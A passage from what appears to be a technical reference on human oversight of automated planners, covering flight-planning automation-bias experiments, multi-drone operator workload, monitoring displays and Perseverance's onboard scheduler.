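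The software showed a map of the United States on one screen, with the aircraft, the airways between named waypoints, and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. A second screen listed each leg of a route with its altitude and turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and remaining fuel. Each pilot used one of three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot clicked on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel.
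- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had both of those tools, but the computer also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. It looked for a route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation.

The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each version and recorded what the pilots said as they worked. The researchers found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance.

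### What pilots noticed when they drew the route

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots routed the flight north of it. Nine of the ten with the request version and nine of the ten with the automatic version chose the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the pilots who sketched routes did so, while six kept further away.

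Layton and colleagues trace the difference to a single waypoint. A pilot drawing the route leg by leg had to decide there whether to continue along the north or turn towards the destination. The pilot zoomed in, saw that the shorter leg ran close to the forecast storm, and so had reason to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots with the other two versions, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and concluded it was fine.

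Before asking the computer, one of them had said he wanted to go north. The computer's route also went north, but his preference was too general to cover the risky leg.

Both routes in Case 1 were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake. Layton and colleagues had not predicted the difference. They admit that, as designers, they had failed to consider the forecast's uncertainty, much like the pilots with the automatic version.

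In Case 2, the computer's proposals helped pilots avoid headwinds. Without them, four of the ten sketchers flew south around a storm, into headwinds that increased fuel use by about 3% and added eight minutes. Three sketchers had never opened the wind map. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the request version.

### Case 3: a gap between two storms

The third flight had left Cheyenne, Wyoming, for San Antonio, Texas, two minutes earlier. Thunderstorms were scattered across a large area, with tops as high as 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. It could go east or west, but both ways had problems.

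The computer treated the forecast as certain. It proposed an eastern route automatically, and also if the pilot ruled out all turbulence and precipitation. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed a western route. The eastern route ran between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile, and the two storms could have merged with the aircraft between them. Layton and colleagues chose this case because a pilot who knew how unreliable such forecasts are had good reason to reject the eastern route.

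| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out routes both north and south of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The last row shows that nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out at least one alternative in another direction, more than in either of the other groups. This rules out the simplest explanation, that they accepted the proposal without thinking. All 30 pilots also displayed the radar picture. The term "automation bias" describes the outcome but not how the pilots reached it.

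The think-aloud records show several of them following the same path:

1. The pilot saw the eastern route first.
2. The pilot produced a western route, either by sketching it or by relaxing the limits and asking the computer.
3. On the turbulence display, the western route had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight.
4. The pilot rejected the western route for that reason alone.
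5. No other route came to mind, so the pilot went back to the eastern one without considering how the storms beside it might develop.

One pilot compared the eastern route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, rejected it because of turbulence and accepted the computer's proposal. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

The comparison in step 3 also favoured the computer. The computer had searched for a route without forecast turbulence, and the pilots checked its proposal against the same forecast, so the proposal was bound to look good. The pilots' own knowledge of Texas thunderstorms was an independent source, but no screen prompted them to use it. A drone controller has the same problem when the planner and the map on the laptop use the same wrong position.

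A pilot with the request version began in much the same way but finished better. He asked for a route without turbulence or precipitation and got the eastern one, then sketched a western route and found the turbulence. He kept the western route and raised the altitude of the affected leg. He then looked for the cause of the turbulence, compared two western routes and chose one, knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed.

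Drawing the route did not prevent one sketcher from choosing the east. He picked each waypoint by asking which of the next few was further from a storm, which led him to Amarillo and then to Wichita Falls. He never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. He also used the forecast map for the first part of the flight, where the current weather mattered more, and some pilots seemed unaware of which map they had open. In the debriefing, he too said that the west was clearly better. A debriefing question can hint that something was wrong, but both men evidently knew enough to reject the route they chose.

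Another sketcher avoided the gap by going east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route.

### What ten pilots per group can show

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route, but this compares four pilots with one. If five of the 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15% of the time. An experiment would need roughly 30 pilots per group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 10% and 40%.

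The evidence that the computer's proposals changed what pilots did is stronger than the evidence that they caused bad decisions. In Case 1, chance alone would produce differences in route choice this large in fewer than 1 in 200 experiments. The think-aloud records from both Case 1 and Case 3 also suggest that pilots who started from a finished route thought less about whether the forecast might be wrong.

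The automatic group's results also give a rough measure of how often pilots accept poor proposals and reject sound ones. Six of the ten pilots rejected the poor proposal. The proposals in the other three cases were sound, and in four of those 30 decisions the pilot went a different way or kept a different distance from the storm. Those four decisions did little harm. In Case 4, for example, going south of an isolated storm instead of north used about 2% more fuel and took three minutes longer, and some pilots reasonably thought the extra safety was worth it. Rejecting a sound route does much less harm when the alternative is another route than when it is an engine cut, as it was for Watchkeeper's crew.

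If the recognition rate were 0.6 instead of the invented 0.7, the chain from the start of this reference would catch 39% of wrong plans. But six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the share caught could be between 17% and 57%.

The experiment also included only one bad proposal, with one kind of flaw. Every pilot solved the cases in the same order, so those in the automatic group saw two good proposals before the bad one, which may have made them more trusting. Each pilot worked alone, without the co-pilot and dispatcher who would normally take part in the decision. The pilots were in no real danger, which may have made them less careful, although being in an experiment may also have made them more alert to trick questions than they would be on a routine flight.

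The software dates from the early 1990s. A modern planner could avoid this flaw by accounting for forecast uncertainty, but planners still omit some factors. A diversion assistant that researchers tested in 2024 did not account for how many other aircraft were heading for the same airport.

### The same cases on the ground

Airline dispatchers prepare flight plans and follow flights from the ground, so their work is more like a ground controller's than a pilot's work is. Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993). Smith, McCoy and Layton then analyzed the dispatchers and the 30 pilots together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997). Brittle software works well in the situations its designers anticipated but can fail badly in others.

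Smith and colleagues say that a person in the loop is typically the "safety valve" for such software, and conclude that how well this safeguard works depends heavily on what the computer does. When the computer made an early recommendation, it influenced how people assessed the situation as well as how they evaluated the alternatives. The influence on assessment is worse for a safety case, because a controller who has misjudged the situation will probably judge every option badly.

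The 30 pilots were evidently the same ones as in the 1994 paper, so only the dispatchers added new evidence. The dispatchers' results extend the finding to people whose job is to plan from the ground. Among the pilots, the effect was 30 percentage points in the one case with a poor proposal, but this estimate is uncertain because each group had only ten people.

### Forming a view first

If an early proposal narrows what people examine, one remedy is to withhold it until they have made their own decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, review experiments that tried this and others that made people wait before seeing the advice. These measures reduced overreliance, but users disliked them and got no help from the computer while making their first decision. Almost all of this research used simple, artificial tasks and participants without expert knowledge.

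The delay can also be dangerous. The controller whose drone was flying towards the prison had 50 seconds to spare, so a minute spent forming an independent view would have been too long. A few minutes matter much less for a flight that is still hours from its destination.

Giving people the chance to think first may not be enough. In the 1994 experiment, pilots with the request version could study the weather for as long as they liked before asking the computer for a route, but three of the ten still chose the eastern route in Case 3. A designer who wants an independent view from pilots would have to require one, in enough detail to cover the leg or assumption that could be wrong.

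Zhang and colleagues tested a way of helping pilots earlier without giving them an answer. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flying hours, and put them in an Airbus simulator with a tablet that helped them choose a diversion airport. Each pilot used one of four versions. One recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another gave hints throughout the flight, such as marking a wet runway, but never recommended an airport. A third combined the hints with recommendations in an emergency, and the fourth gave neither.

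In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The tablet's first recommendation was Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate, which has good ground connections. But the software did not consider traffic, and other flights to Hamburg would divert to Hanover too. Hanover had filled up in the real event on which the researchers based the scenario. Four other pilots, whom the researchers had consulted beforehand, raised this problem without prompting and named Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig as good choices.

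Most pilots in this scenario came up with their own options, including all of those who saw recommendations. Even so, some behaved like the pilots in Case 3. At least three checked their own options first, found none satisfactory, and then chose a recommended airport. Others edited the software's criteria to see whether their preferred airport would move up the list. Those who succeeded took the new ranking as confirmation, even though they had changed the criteria to get it. One pilot could not get the ranking he wanted, which led him to reconsider.

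Zhang and colleagues conclude that hints during normal flight helped pilots think beyond what the software covered, and that pilots decided faster with both hints and recommendations. But a recommendation could interrupt a pilot's own reasoning. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers told the pilots that the software ignored anything outside its table and encouraged them to think beyond it. The pilots in Case 3 had no such reminder on their screens.

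Software can also direct a person's attention without showing its own conclusion. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues that shows pathologists the parts of an image that may contain a tumour, but not how it classified them. The system errs on the side of marking too many areas, so pathologists who find no tumour in them can be fairly sure the rest of the image is clear. Flight-planning software could similarly zoom in on the legs closest to a storm before showing a complete route.

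### Several routes, or a critic

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. In Case 3, the western route would then have been on the screen from the start, and pilots would have had to look at the weather to choose between the two. They also warned that people may fixate on the routes they are given and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that one of the given routes is poor.

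Options from one planner are likely to share the same omissions. After Hamburg closed, the diversion assistant offered up to three airports but left out Berlin because its weather was slightly worse. The assistant's scoring did not account for Berlin being less likely to fill up.

Alternatively, the person can make a plan first and the computer can then critique it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues called this interactive critiquing and tested it on the identification of antibodies in blood, in a 1999 paper that Smith lists in *Personal favorites from our work at OSU*. With this approach, people don't see a computer's proposal before they make their own plan, and the computer could have flagged the headwinds to the sketchers in Case 2.

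In Case 3, a critic that relied on the forecast would have made matters worse. It would have warned pilots who chose the better, western route about turbulence, and it would have raised no objection to the eastern route, which pilots who chose it would have taken as approval. Layton and colleagues proposed an alert that would avoid this by warning when a route came too close to a developing storm, or by stopping the computer from suggesting such a route. That requires the designers to know about the flaw in advance. They also suggested that crews and dispatchers look at each other's routes, which doesn't require this knowledge, provided the second person hasn't already seen the computer's choice.

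Flyways, software made by Airspace Intelligence, alerts airline dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan a route, such as a small change that would save seven minutes by using a better wind. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America. They clearly did not approve everything, but the figure does not show how many of the accepted routes were poor or how many of the others were good. Some suggestions may also have lapsed because the dispatcher was busy with another flight.

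## Experiments with one operator supervising several vehicles

The airline pilots in the flight-planning experiment had more than 20 minutes for each flight. An operator supervising several vehicles has much less time, because another vehicle may re-plan before the operator has finished checking the previous plan.

The reasons for giving one person several vehicles are largely economic. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues expect that remote operators will have to manage several aircraft at once for drone and air-taxi services to reduce costs and meet demand. Cook and Smallman report that earlier attempts, such as a US Air Force programme for its Predator drones, had limited success.

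### A limit on the number of vehicles

Suppose an operator supervises *N* vehicles, each vehicle re-plans *r* times an hour, and checking a plan takes *c* hours. The checks then fill a share *u* of the operator's time:

*u* = *N* × *r* × *c*

The operator can keep up only if *u*, the share of their time needed to check plans, is less than 1. The number of vehicles must therefore be below 1 ÷ (*r* × *c*), where *r* is the number of re-plans per vehicle per hour and *c* is the time each check takes, in hours. If each vehicle re-plans six times an hour and a check takes one minute, the limit is 10 vehicles. If launches, radio calls and other work take 30% of the operator's time, the limit falls to 7.

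Delays become a problem well before that. If vehicles re-plan at random moments and every check takes equally long, a new plan waits on average

wait = *c* × *u* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*))

before the operator gets to it. Take the drone that was flying towards the prison and would reach it in 90 seconds. Reporting and command delays used 5 of those seconds and a one-minute check uses another 60, so the plan can wait no more than 25 seconds. The table uses the same invented figures and assumes no other work.

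| Vehicles | Share of time spent checking | Average wait | Plans that wait more than 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 8 s | 13% |
| 4 | 40% | 20 s | 29% |
| 6 | 60% | 45 s | 49% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 min | 72% |
| 9 | 90% | 4.5 min | 85% |

With six vehicles, the operator is free 40% of the time but still reaches almost half of the plans too late. A manager who looked only at the operator's free time might well conclude that the operator could supervise a seventh vehicle.

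The formula also assumes that the vehicles re-plan independently. If a storm makes six drones re-plan at once, the operator starts on the last plan five minutes later, even if the rest of the day has been quiet.

Without a second monitor, the operator can shorten the queue only by checking faster. With six vehicles, cutting each check to half a minute reduces the average wait from 45 seconds to about 6. But it also halves the time the operator has to recognise an error, which weakens the check itself. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) presents a fuller method for predicting how changes to the team and the system affect performance.

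### Four dials and a green light

The workload limit assumes that the operator tries to check everything. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on whether people do so. The participants did simulated cockpit work rather than supervising a fleet of drones, but they also had to divide their attention between automation and other tasks. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the details.

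Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. The third task was to watch four dials for temperature and pressure, and the computer did most of this for them. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position:

1. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds.
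2. If the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the right key.
3. If nobody responded within 10 seconds, the fault disappeared and counted as a miss.

For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some of them and nine (56.25%) for the others. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes.

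Participants with variable automation and those with constant automation did not differ significantly in how many automation failures they caught in the first 10 minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80%, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the automation shut down completely, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

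The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions every 10 minutes did no better than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way, and that variation keeps them from doing so.

Workload also mattered. In a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 participants, monitoring the dials was the only task. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability had no effect. They could evidently see the failures, but had missed them when two other tasks competed for their attention.

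The instructions probably contributed to the misses. The researchers told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Someone who followed that advice would look at the dials less often. The researchers recorded whether participants detected faults but did not track where they looked, so a participant who missed a fault may not have looked at the dial, or may have looked without recognising the fault. All participants received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between constant and variable automation.

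A reliable machine with an inattentive supervisor can miss more malfunctions than a less reliable machine with an attentive one. In 20 minutes, the variable automation left nine of 32 malfunctions to the participant, who would miss about two at a detection rate of 80%. The more reliable constant automation left only four, but a supervisor who caught just one of those (a rate invented for illustration) would miss three. If the automation detected 99% of malfunctions, it would miss only about one an hour, and the supervisor could miss all of these with little effect on the total left uncorrected. Inattention would then matter mainly when the automation broke down completely.

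### Approving plans or vetoing them

In 2002 Ruff and colleagues compared three ways for one person to control several simulated drones searching for targets. The operator either did the work manually, approved the automation's proposals or had a veto over them. The researchers also varied how good the automation's advice was. Performance was clearly better when the operator approved proposals than with either of the other methods.

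That result does not hold for every task. In another simulation, one operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets in limited time. Veto mode did best on several measures of performance, but it also led drones to destroy friendly targets more often. An average mission score can hide these errors, because a fast system earns points continually and makes its worst mistake only occasionally.

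The queue explains part of the difference. With six drones and the figures from the table, a plan in approval mode waits 45 seconds for the operator and another 60 for the check. If the drones hover in the meantime, they spend about a sixth of their flying time waiting for approval, or more than half if there are nine drones. In veto mode the drones don't wait, but any plan the operator reaches late is already in effect.

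A mixed system could require approval only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as before a weapons launch, and leave detours around weather to veto mode. The operator would have fewer plans to approve, so each would wait less. But if the software misclassified a dangerous plan as a routine detour, the plan would go ahead without approval.

### A prompt every 30 seconds

Automated planners can produce new schedules within seconds, so designers have to decide how often to show one to the operator. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates on people supervising a simulated group of unmanned vehicles of different types. Rapid re-planning increased the operators' workload and worsened mission performance.

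The prompts came no more often than every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. A button turned green and a sound played when the software had a schedule it rated better than the current one. The operator could accept the new schedule, reject it or try to change it. If the operator did nothing, the vehicles continued with the last approved plan, although they could swap tasks among themselves without the operator's approval.

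At least a third of the operators did not follow the prompts' set intervals, and about 35% said that the planner frustrated them. Those who worked with the planner had better results and a lower workload than those who ignored it. But operators chose whether to follow the prompts, so following them may not have caused the better results. For instance, operators with video game experience cooperated with the planner more, and they may also have been quicker with the controls.

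Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let operators change how often they were prompted. The 29 participants were between 18 and 31 years old, and about a third had military experience. Each did three 15-minute missions, each with a different starting interval between prompts, and could turn a dial to set the interval anywhere from one second to six minutes or switch the prompts off.

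| Starting interval | Most prompts possible in 15 min, if unchanged | Operators who never changed it | Median interval over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30 | 12 of 29 | 30 s |
| 45 s | 20 | 13 of 29 | 45 s |
| 120 s | 7 | 8 of 29 | 93 s |

At every starting interval, more than half of the operators turned the dial, but they tended to stay near the starting value. A designer who adds such a dial therefore still has to choose that value with care. Changes were most common when the interval started at 120 seconds, usually to get prompts more often. Clare and colleagues suggest that operators were bored with the long wait.

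Success meant finding targets, keeping track of them, destroying the hostile ones and covering the search area. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time. Operators who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets. The area covered did not differ significantly.

Workload does not easily explain these differences. Clare and colleagues measured it as the percentage of time an operator was busy, and it was about the same for all three starting intervals. The average time between occasions when operators opened the planner to compare schedules was also about the same. The sound and the green button may have interrupted other work even when the operator ignored them, but the experiment could not confirm this because it did not separate the effects of the prompts from those of the checks.

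The experiment also did not measure how well people catch bad plans, because nobody planted wrong schedules and counted how many the operators rejected. If the planner was usually right, an operator could have accepted every schedule and still scored well. *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* reports that people who guided such planners improved the performance of the whole system by up to 50%, though not on tasks that needed rapid and precise calculation. People can therefore improve a planner's results without reliably catching its mistakes.

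### Showing the planner's reasons

An operator with a minute for each plan might recognise more errors if the display explained why the planner chose that plan. In 2016 Mercado and colleagues tested this with operators who sent several unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, software recommended a best plan and an alternative. One version of the display gave basic information about the plans, another added the software's reasons, and a third also gave the software's predictions and their uncertainty.

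In three of every eight missions, the software's top-rated plan was wrong because it did not account for outside information, such as new intelligence or what the commander wanted. With the fuller displays, operators made better decisions and trusted the software more, and they did not take longer or report a higher workload.

Experiments of this kind, which Stowers, Bhaskara, Loft and their co-workers later took further, need two scores for each display. One is the share of good plans that people accept and the other is the share of bad plans that they reject. Someone who always took the best-rated plan would be right in five missions out of eight without checking anything. Suppose two operators each get six right:

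| Operator | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 8 |

Operators A and B have equal totals but are very different safeguards. If one plan in 100 were wrong, Operator A would miss two-thirds of the wrong plans but never reject a good one, while Operator B would catch every wrong plan but reject about 40 good ones for each wrong one caught. A display that raised trust could easily make people act like Operator A, so a better total combined with more trust is not enough to show that the operator has become a better safeguard.

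An explanation also needs data from the vehicle. The NASA ground station that Politowicz and colleagues describe can draw the new path when a drone reroutes around other aircraft or a forbidden area, and can mark which directions are safe to fly. But when controllers tried the station in 2021 and 2022, the vehicles could not send it the data these features needed. Each controller had only one vehicle, so the tests provide little evidence about a busy operator with several.

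In another NASA study, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had people follow flights from a ground station with and without features meant to help them work with the automation. Participants preferred the features, which is a reason to develop them. But people can prefer a display that makes them feel informed even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display for comparing whole plans. It was developed with fighter pilots, who may one day command a group of drones from the cockpit. The screen shows the current plan beside one or more alternatives and rates each for expected success, fit with the mission's objectives, and risk. Grey icons mark aspects of a plan that are as they should be, while yellow and red icons mark problems. The pilot can click on an icon for details. Earlier displays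 with the same kind of icons did well in simulator studies, but Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated this one with pilots.

The layout should save time, because the pilot can see at a glance which plan carries more risk. But it may not reveal a planner's mistake. If the ratings come from the planner, a threat missing from the planner's data will leave the icons grey. A single figure such as "40% success" also hides how uncertain the estimate is. If bad data could move the figure anywhere between 10% and 70%, a pilot should treat it very differently from a firm 40%.

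### Ten pilots and four firefighting drones

NASA has tested an assistant that alerts the operator when a mission becomes riskier. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues asked ten licensed drone pilots to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to contain it. Each pilot flew four missions of about 15 minutes each, two with the assistant and two without.

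Each mission had one of two problems. In some missions, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and the best response was to send that drone home and give the rest of its route to another. In the others, the weather changed and visibility dropped for all four drones, which the pilot could bring home with a single command.

The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100, a small graph of the last four minutes, and a chat message when the score changed. Pilots could type "why" to get the reasons. At a score of 50, the assistant also recommended a response and selected it on the screen, so the pilot only had to confirm it. Without the assistant, pilots had the same battery and weather information and the same commands, but had to notice the problem themselves.

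| Problem | Assistant | Pilots who acted | Average time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery drain in one drone | Off | 2 of 10 | 78 s |
| Battery drain in one drone | On | 10 of 10 | 43 s |
| Poor visibility for all drones | Off | 5 of 10 | 67 s |
| Poor visibility for all drones | On | 10 of 10 | 34 s |

The times leave out pilots who never acted, so they understate how much the assistant helped. The 43-second average also covers only five of the ten pilots who acted. Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in overall performance, and stress that they were exploring measures for later studies. But eight pilots dealt with the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none did so only when they lacked it. If the assistant made no difference, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than 1% of experiments. The split for the weather problem was five to none, which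 would occur in about 6%.

Without the assistant, most pilots supervising four drones failed to notice that one battery was draining abnormally, although the reading was on the screen. The pilots rated their workload as low in every condition, and about the same with the assistant as without it, so overwork does not explain the misses.

The assistant's good results depend on its having been right every time. The researchers scripted its risk scores and recommendations, and nine of the ten pilots followed its advice in both missions (the tenth acted before it had given any). The experiment therefore showed that pilots nearly always accepted correct advice, but it did not test whether they would reject wrong advice.

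Future tests could include a battery that drains while the risk score stays green. Pilots who rely on the assistant might then ignore the battery reading, which would be automation bias. Only two in ten pilots noticed the battery problem unaided, so relying on the assistant could lower that rate only a little. An assistant that failed to warn about the weather could do more harm, because half of the pilots noticed that problem unaided.

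The pilots liked the assistant, and all ten agreed it was useful for the mission. Several wanted it to give its reasons without being asked. One complained that an explanation disappeared before there was time to read it, which would waste seconds in an emergency.

Research on simpler tasks suggests that operators will depend on such an aid most when their work is difficult. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people sorted shapes with the help of automated cues. When the task was difficult, they asked for help more often and the help influenced them more. Valid cues made them more efficient, but unreliable automation could become a hindrance. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) adds that busy operators may stop tracking how reliable a system is and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. This is a conjecture, because the study's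 participants had only one task. If it is right, the times when operators use an aid most are also when they will be slowest to notice that it has become unreliable.

### Software that watches for divergence

Software can also check whether a drone is following the operator's plan. *Design and Test of an Autonomy Monitoring Service to Detect Divergent Behaviors* (Almannaei, 2020) describes a program that simulates a twin of the drone flying the plan in the same wind. The program alerts the operator if the drone's position, altitude, speed, flight mode or waypoints differ too much from the twin's.

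In the tests, the monitored drone was itself simulated. Some trials added environmental effects such as wind, and others imitated an attacker changing the flight plan. The program detected every divergence. Synchronising the drone and its twin took about four seconds on average, and normal variation in position was about 45 metres. A deviation of 20 metres could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary flight, which is a much greater problem between two buildings than over a field.

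Almannaei's summary of the results gives no false-alarm rate, and a detection rate of 100% means little without one. A program that sounded the alarm all the time would also detect every divergence. Suppose a program checks each of four drones every 10 seconds and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. That is 1,440 checks an hour, so the operator gets about three false alarms every two hours. If each drone diverges once in 100 hours, there are 36 false alarms for every true one, and an operator who learned to dismiss the alarms would usually be right.

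When a drone correctly re-plans and turns back because its battery is low, it departs from the plan that the twin is still flying. The program then reports a divergence, and the operator has to decide whether the new plan is good. If the program instead gives the twin each new plan automatically, these alarms stop, but when a new plan is wrong, the twin follows it too and the operator gets no alarm.

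Comparing a drone with its twin works best when the vehicle fails to carry out its plan, as Deep Space 1 did. The comparison would not reveal a false position estimate, because the drone would report the same course as its twin.

The operator also has to know that the monitoring program is still running. A regular test alarm would show this, but it would add to the alarms the operator has to answer.

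### From the simulator to real missions

Failures are far more common in these experiments than in real operations. The participants monitoring the four dials had 12 or 42 automation failures an hour, and the firefighting pilots had one problem every 15 minutes. Suppose an operator supervises four drones that each re-plan six times an hour, and one plan in 10,000 is wrong. A wrong plan would appear about once every 417 hours, or every ten weeks of full-time work.

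People will probably catch a smaller share of errors that are this rare. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes research in which people could not sustain attention efficiently for hours while waiting for infrequent, unpredictable signals. It also notes that operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error in systems that fail once in 10 million hours. A volunteer in a 15-minute test expects something to happen and doesn't have to stay alert for ten weeks.

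Other differences have the opposite effect, making participants less likely than working controllers to notice a fault. Most participants had practiced with their system for an hour or less, and nobody was in danger if they missed a fault. An experienced controller who knows how a particular battery behaves on a cold morning might notice a drain that eight of ten visiting pilots overlooked. The detection rates from these experiments are therefore poor estimates for a safety case, even though errors were more frequent than in real operations.

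Comparisons between displays should carry over better, because both groups in an experiment have the same practice and the same number of faults. An alert that helps people notice a failing battery when they expect trouble should also help when they don't. But the size of the benefit may change, and so may the drawbacks. With one fault every 15 minutes, most alarms are true and people have good reason to respond, whereas with one every ten weeks, the same display could produce hundreds of false alarms between faults.

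An operating company could measure how often its own controllers catch wrong plans by occasionally inserting a simulated one among the real plans, while blocking vehicles from following it. Testing each controller once a week would give about 50 results per controller per year, enough to estimate a detection rate of 50% to within about 14 percentage points. However, the simulated plans would outnumber real errors by about ten to one, so controllers would see wrong plans much more often than before and would probably watch more closely, which would change the detection rate being measured.

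## Perseverance: re-planning on Mars and checking from Earth

Software on NASA's Perseverance rover revises the rover's schedule about 28 times between one plan from Earth and the next. People approve each plan before sending it, but they cannot approve or veto the revisions because they usually learn of them after the rover has acted.

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. For more than two years, people set the times of its activities in advance. On 5 October 2023 the mission handed the timing to the On Board Planner, software aboard the rover, as Chien, Francis and Gaines describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026).

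Scheduling activities at fixed times wasted energy and daylight. The team could not predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so it added a margin to each activity, and the rover often finished early and waited. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study of the older rover Curiosity in which activities used on average 28% less than planned.

### The limits people set

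The planner has a narrower job than Remote Agent, its forerunner on Deep Space 1, which worked out its own tasks from goals. On Perseverance, people write every activity and the commands that carry it out. The planner settles when each activity runs and whether there is room for the optional ones. In the plan file that goes to the rover, people set:

- a priority and a time window for each activity
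- conditions, such as "only after the drive has finished"
- which activities may run at the same time
- the lowest battery charge allowed during the plan and at its end
- which activities are optional

Other software on the rover restricts the planner further. Gaines (2025) explains in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* that the planner cannot move the periods set aside for communication and never operates a motor or camera directly. It can only start a sequence of commands, which then goes through the same checks that guard against human command errors. Separate monitors track power draw, temperatures and battery charge.

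At first, the mission let the planner change when activities happened, but not their order. By May 2024, the planner could also reorder activities within limits set by people and add optional ones.

### Placing activities without backtracking

The scheduler runs when a new plan takes effect, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than scheduled. A timer also starts it about once an hour while the rover is awake, according to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*. Each run works like this:

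1. The scheduler takes the activity with the highest priority.
2. It starts with that activity's time window and removes every start time that would break a limit, for instance by draining the battery too far.
3. It picks one of the remaining start times. If none remains, it leaves the activity out.
4. It moves on to the activity with the next-highest priority and never goes back to change an earlier choice.

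The last step can produce a worse schedule than necessary. Suppose a one-hour rock analysis may start between 10:00 and 13:00, and a lower-priority one-hour weather measurement must start at 10:00. The scheduler puts the rock analysis at 10:00, which leaves no room for the weather measurement. Both would have fitted if the rock analysis had started at 11:00.

In return, the scheduler needs little computing power. The rover's processor runs at 133 MHz, a small fraction of a phone's speed, and about 90 software tasks share it. In the first year, each scheduler run took six seconds on average.

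A second program, the plan controller, checks about once a second whether to start or stop an activity. If the rover is idle, the controller can start the next activity early. If something isn't ready, it can delay the activity. If the delay grows too long, it cancels that start, and the scheduler has to find another.

### Heat, sleep and battery charge

Motors and instruments must reach a safe temperature before the rover uses them. Heating takes longer on a cold morning than in the afternoon, so the energy an activity needs depends on when it starts. The planner divides the day into intervals of 10 to 15 minutes, treats the temperature in each as constant and reads the heating time from a table. Two neighbouring activities that use the same part can share its heating.

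The plan controller then compares the table with the actual temperature. If the part is colder than predicted, heating continues and the activity starts later. If it warms up sooner, the activity can start earlier.

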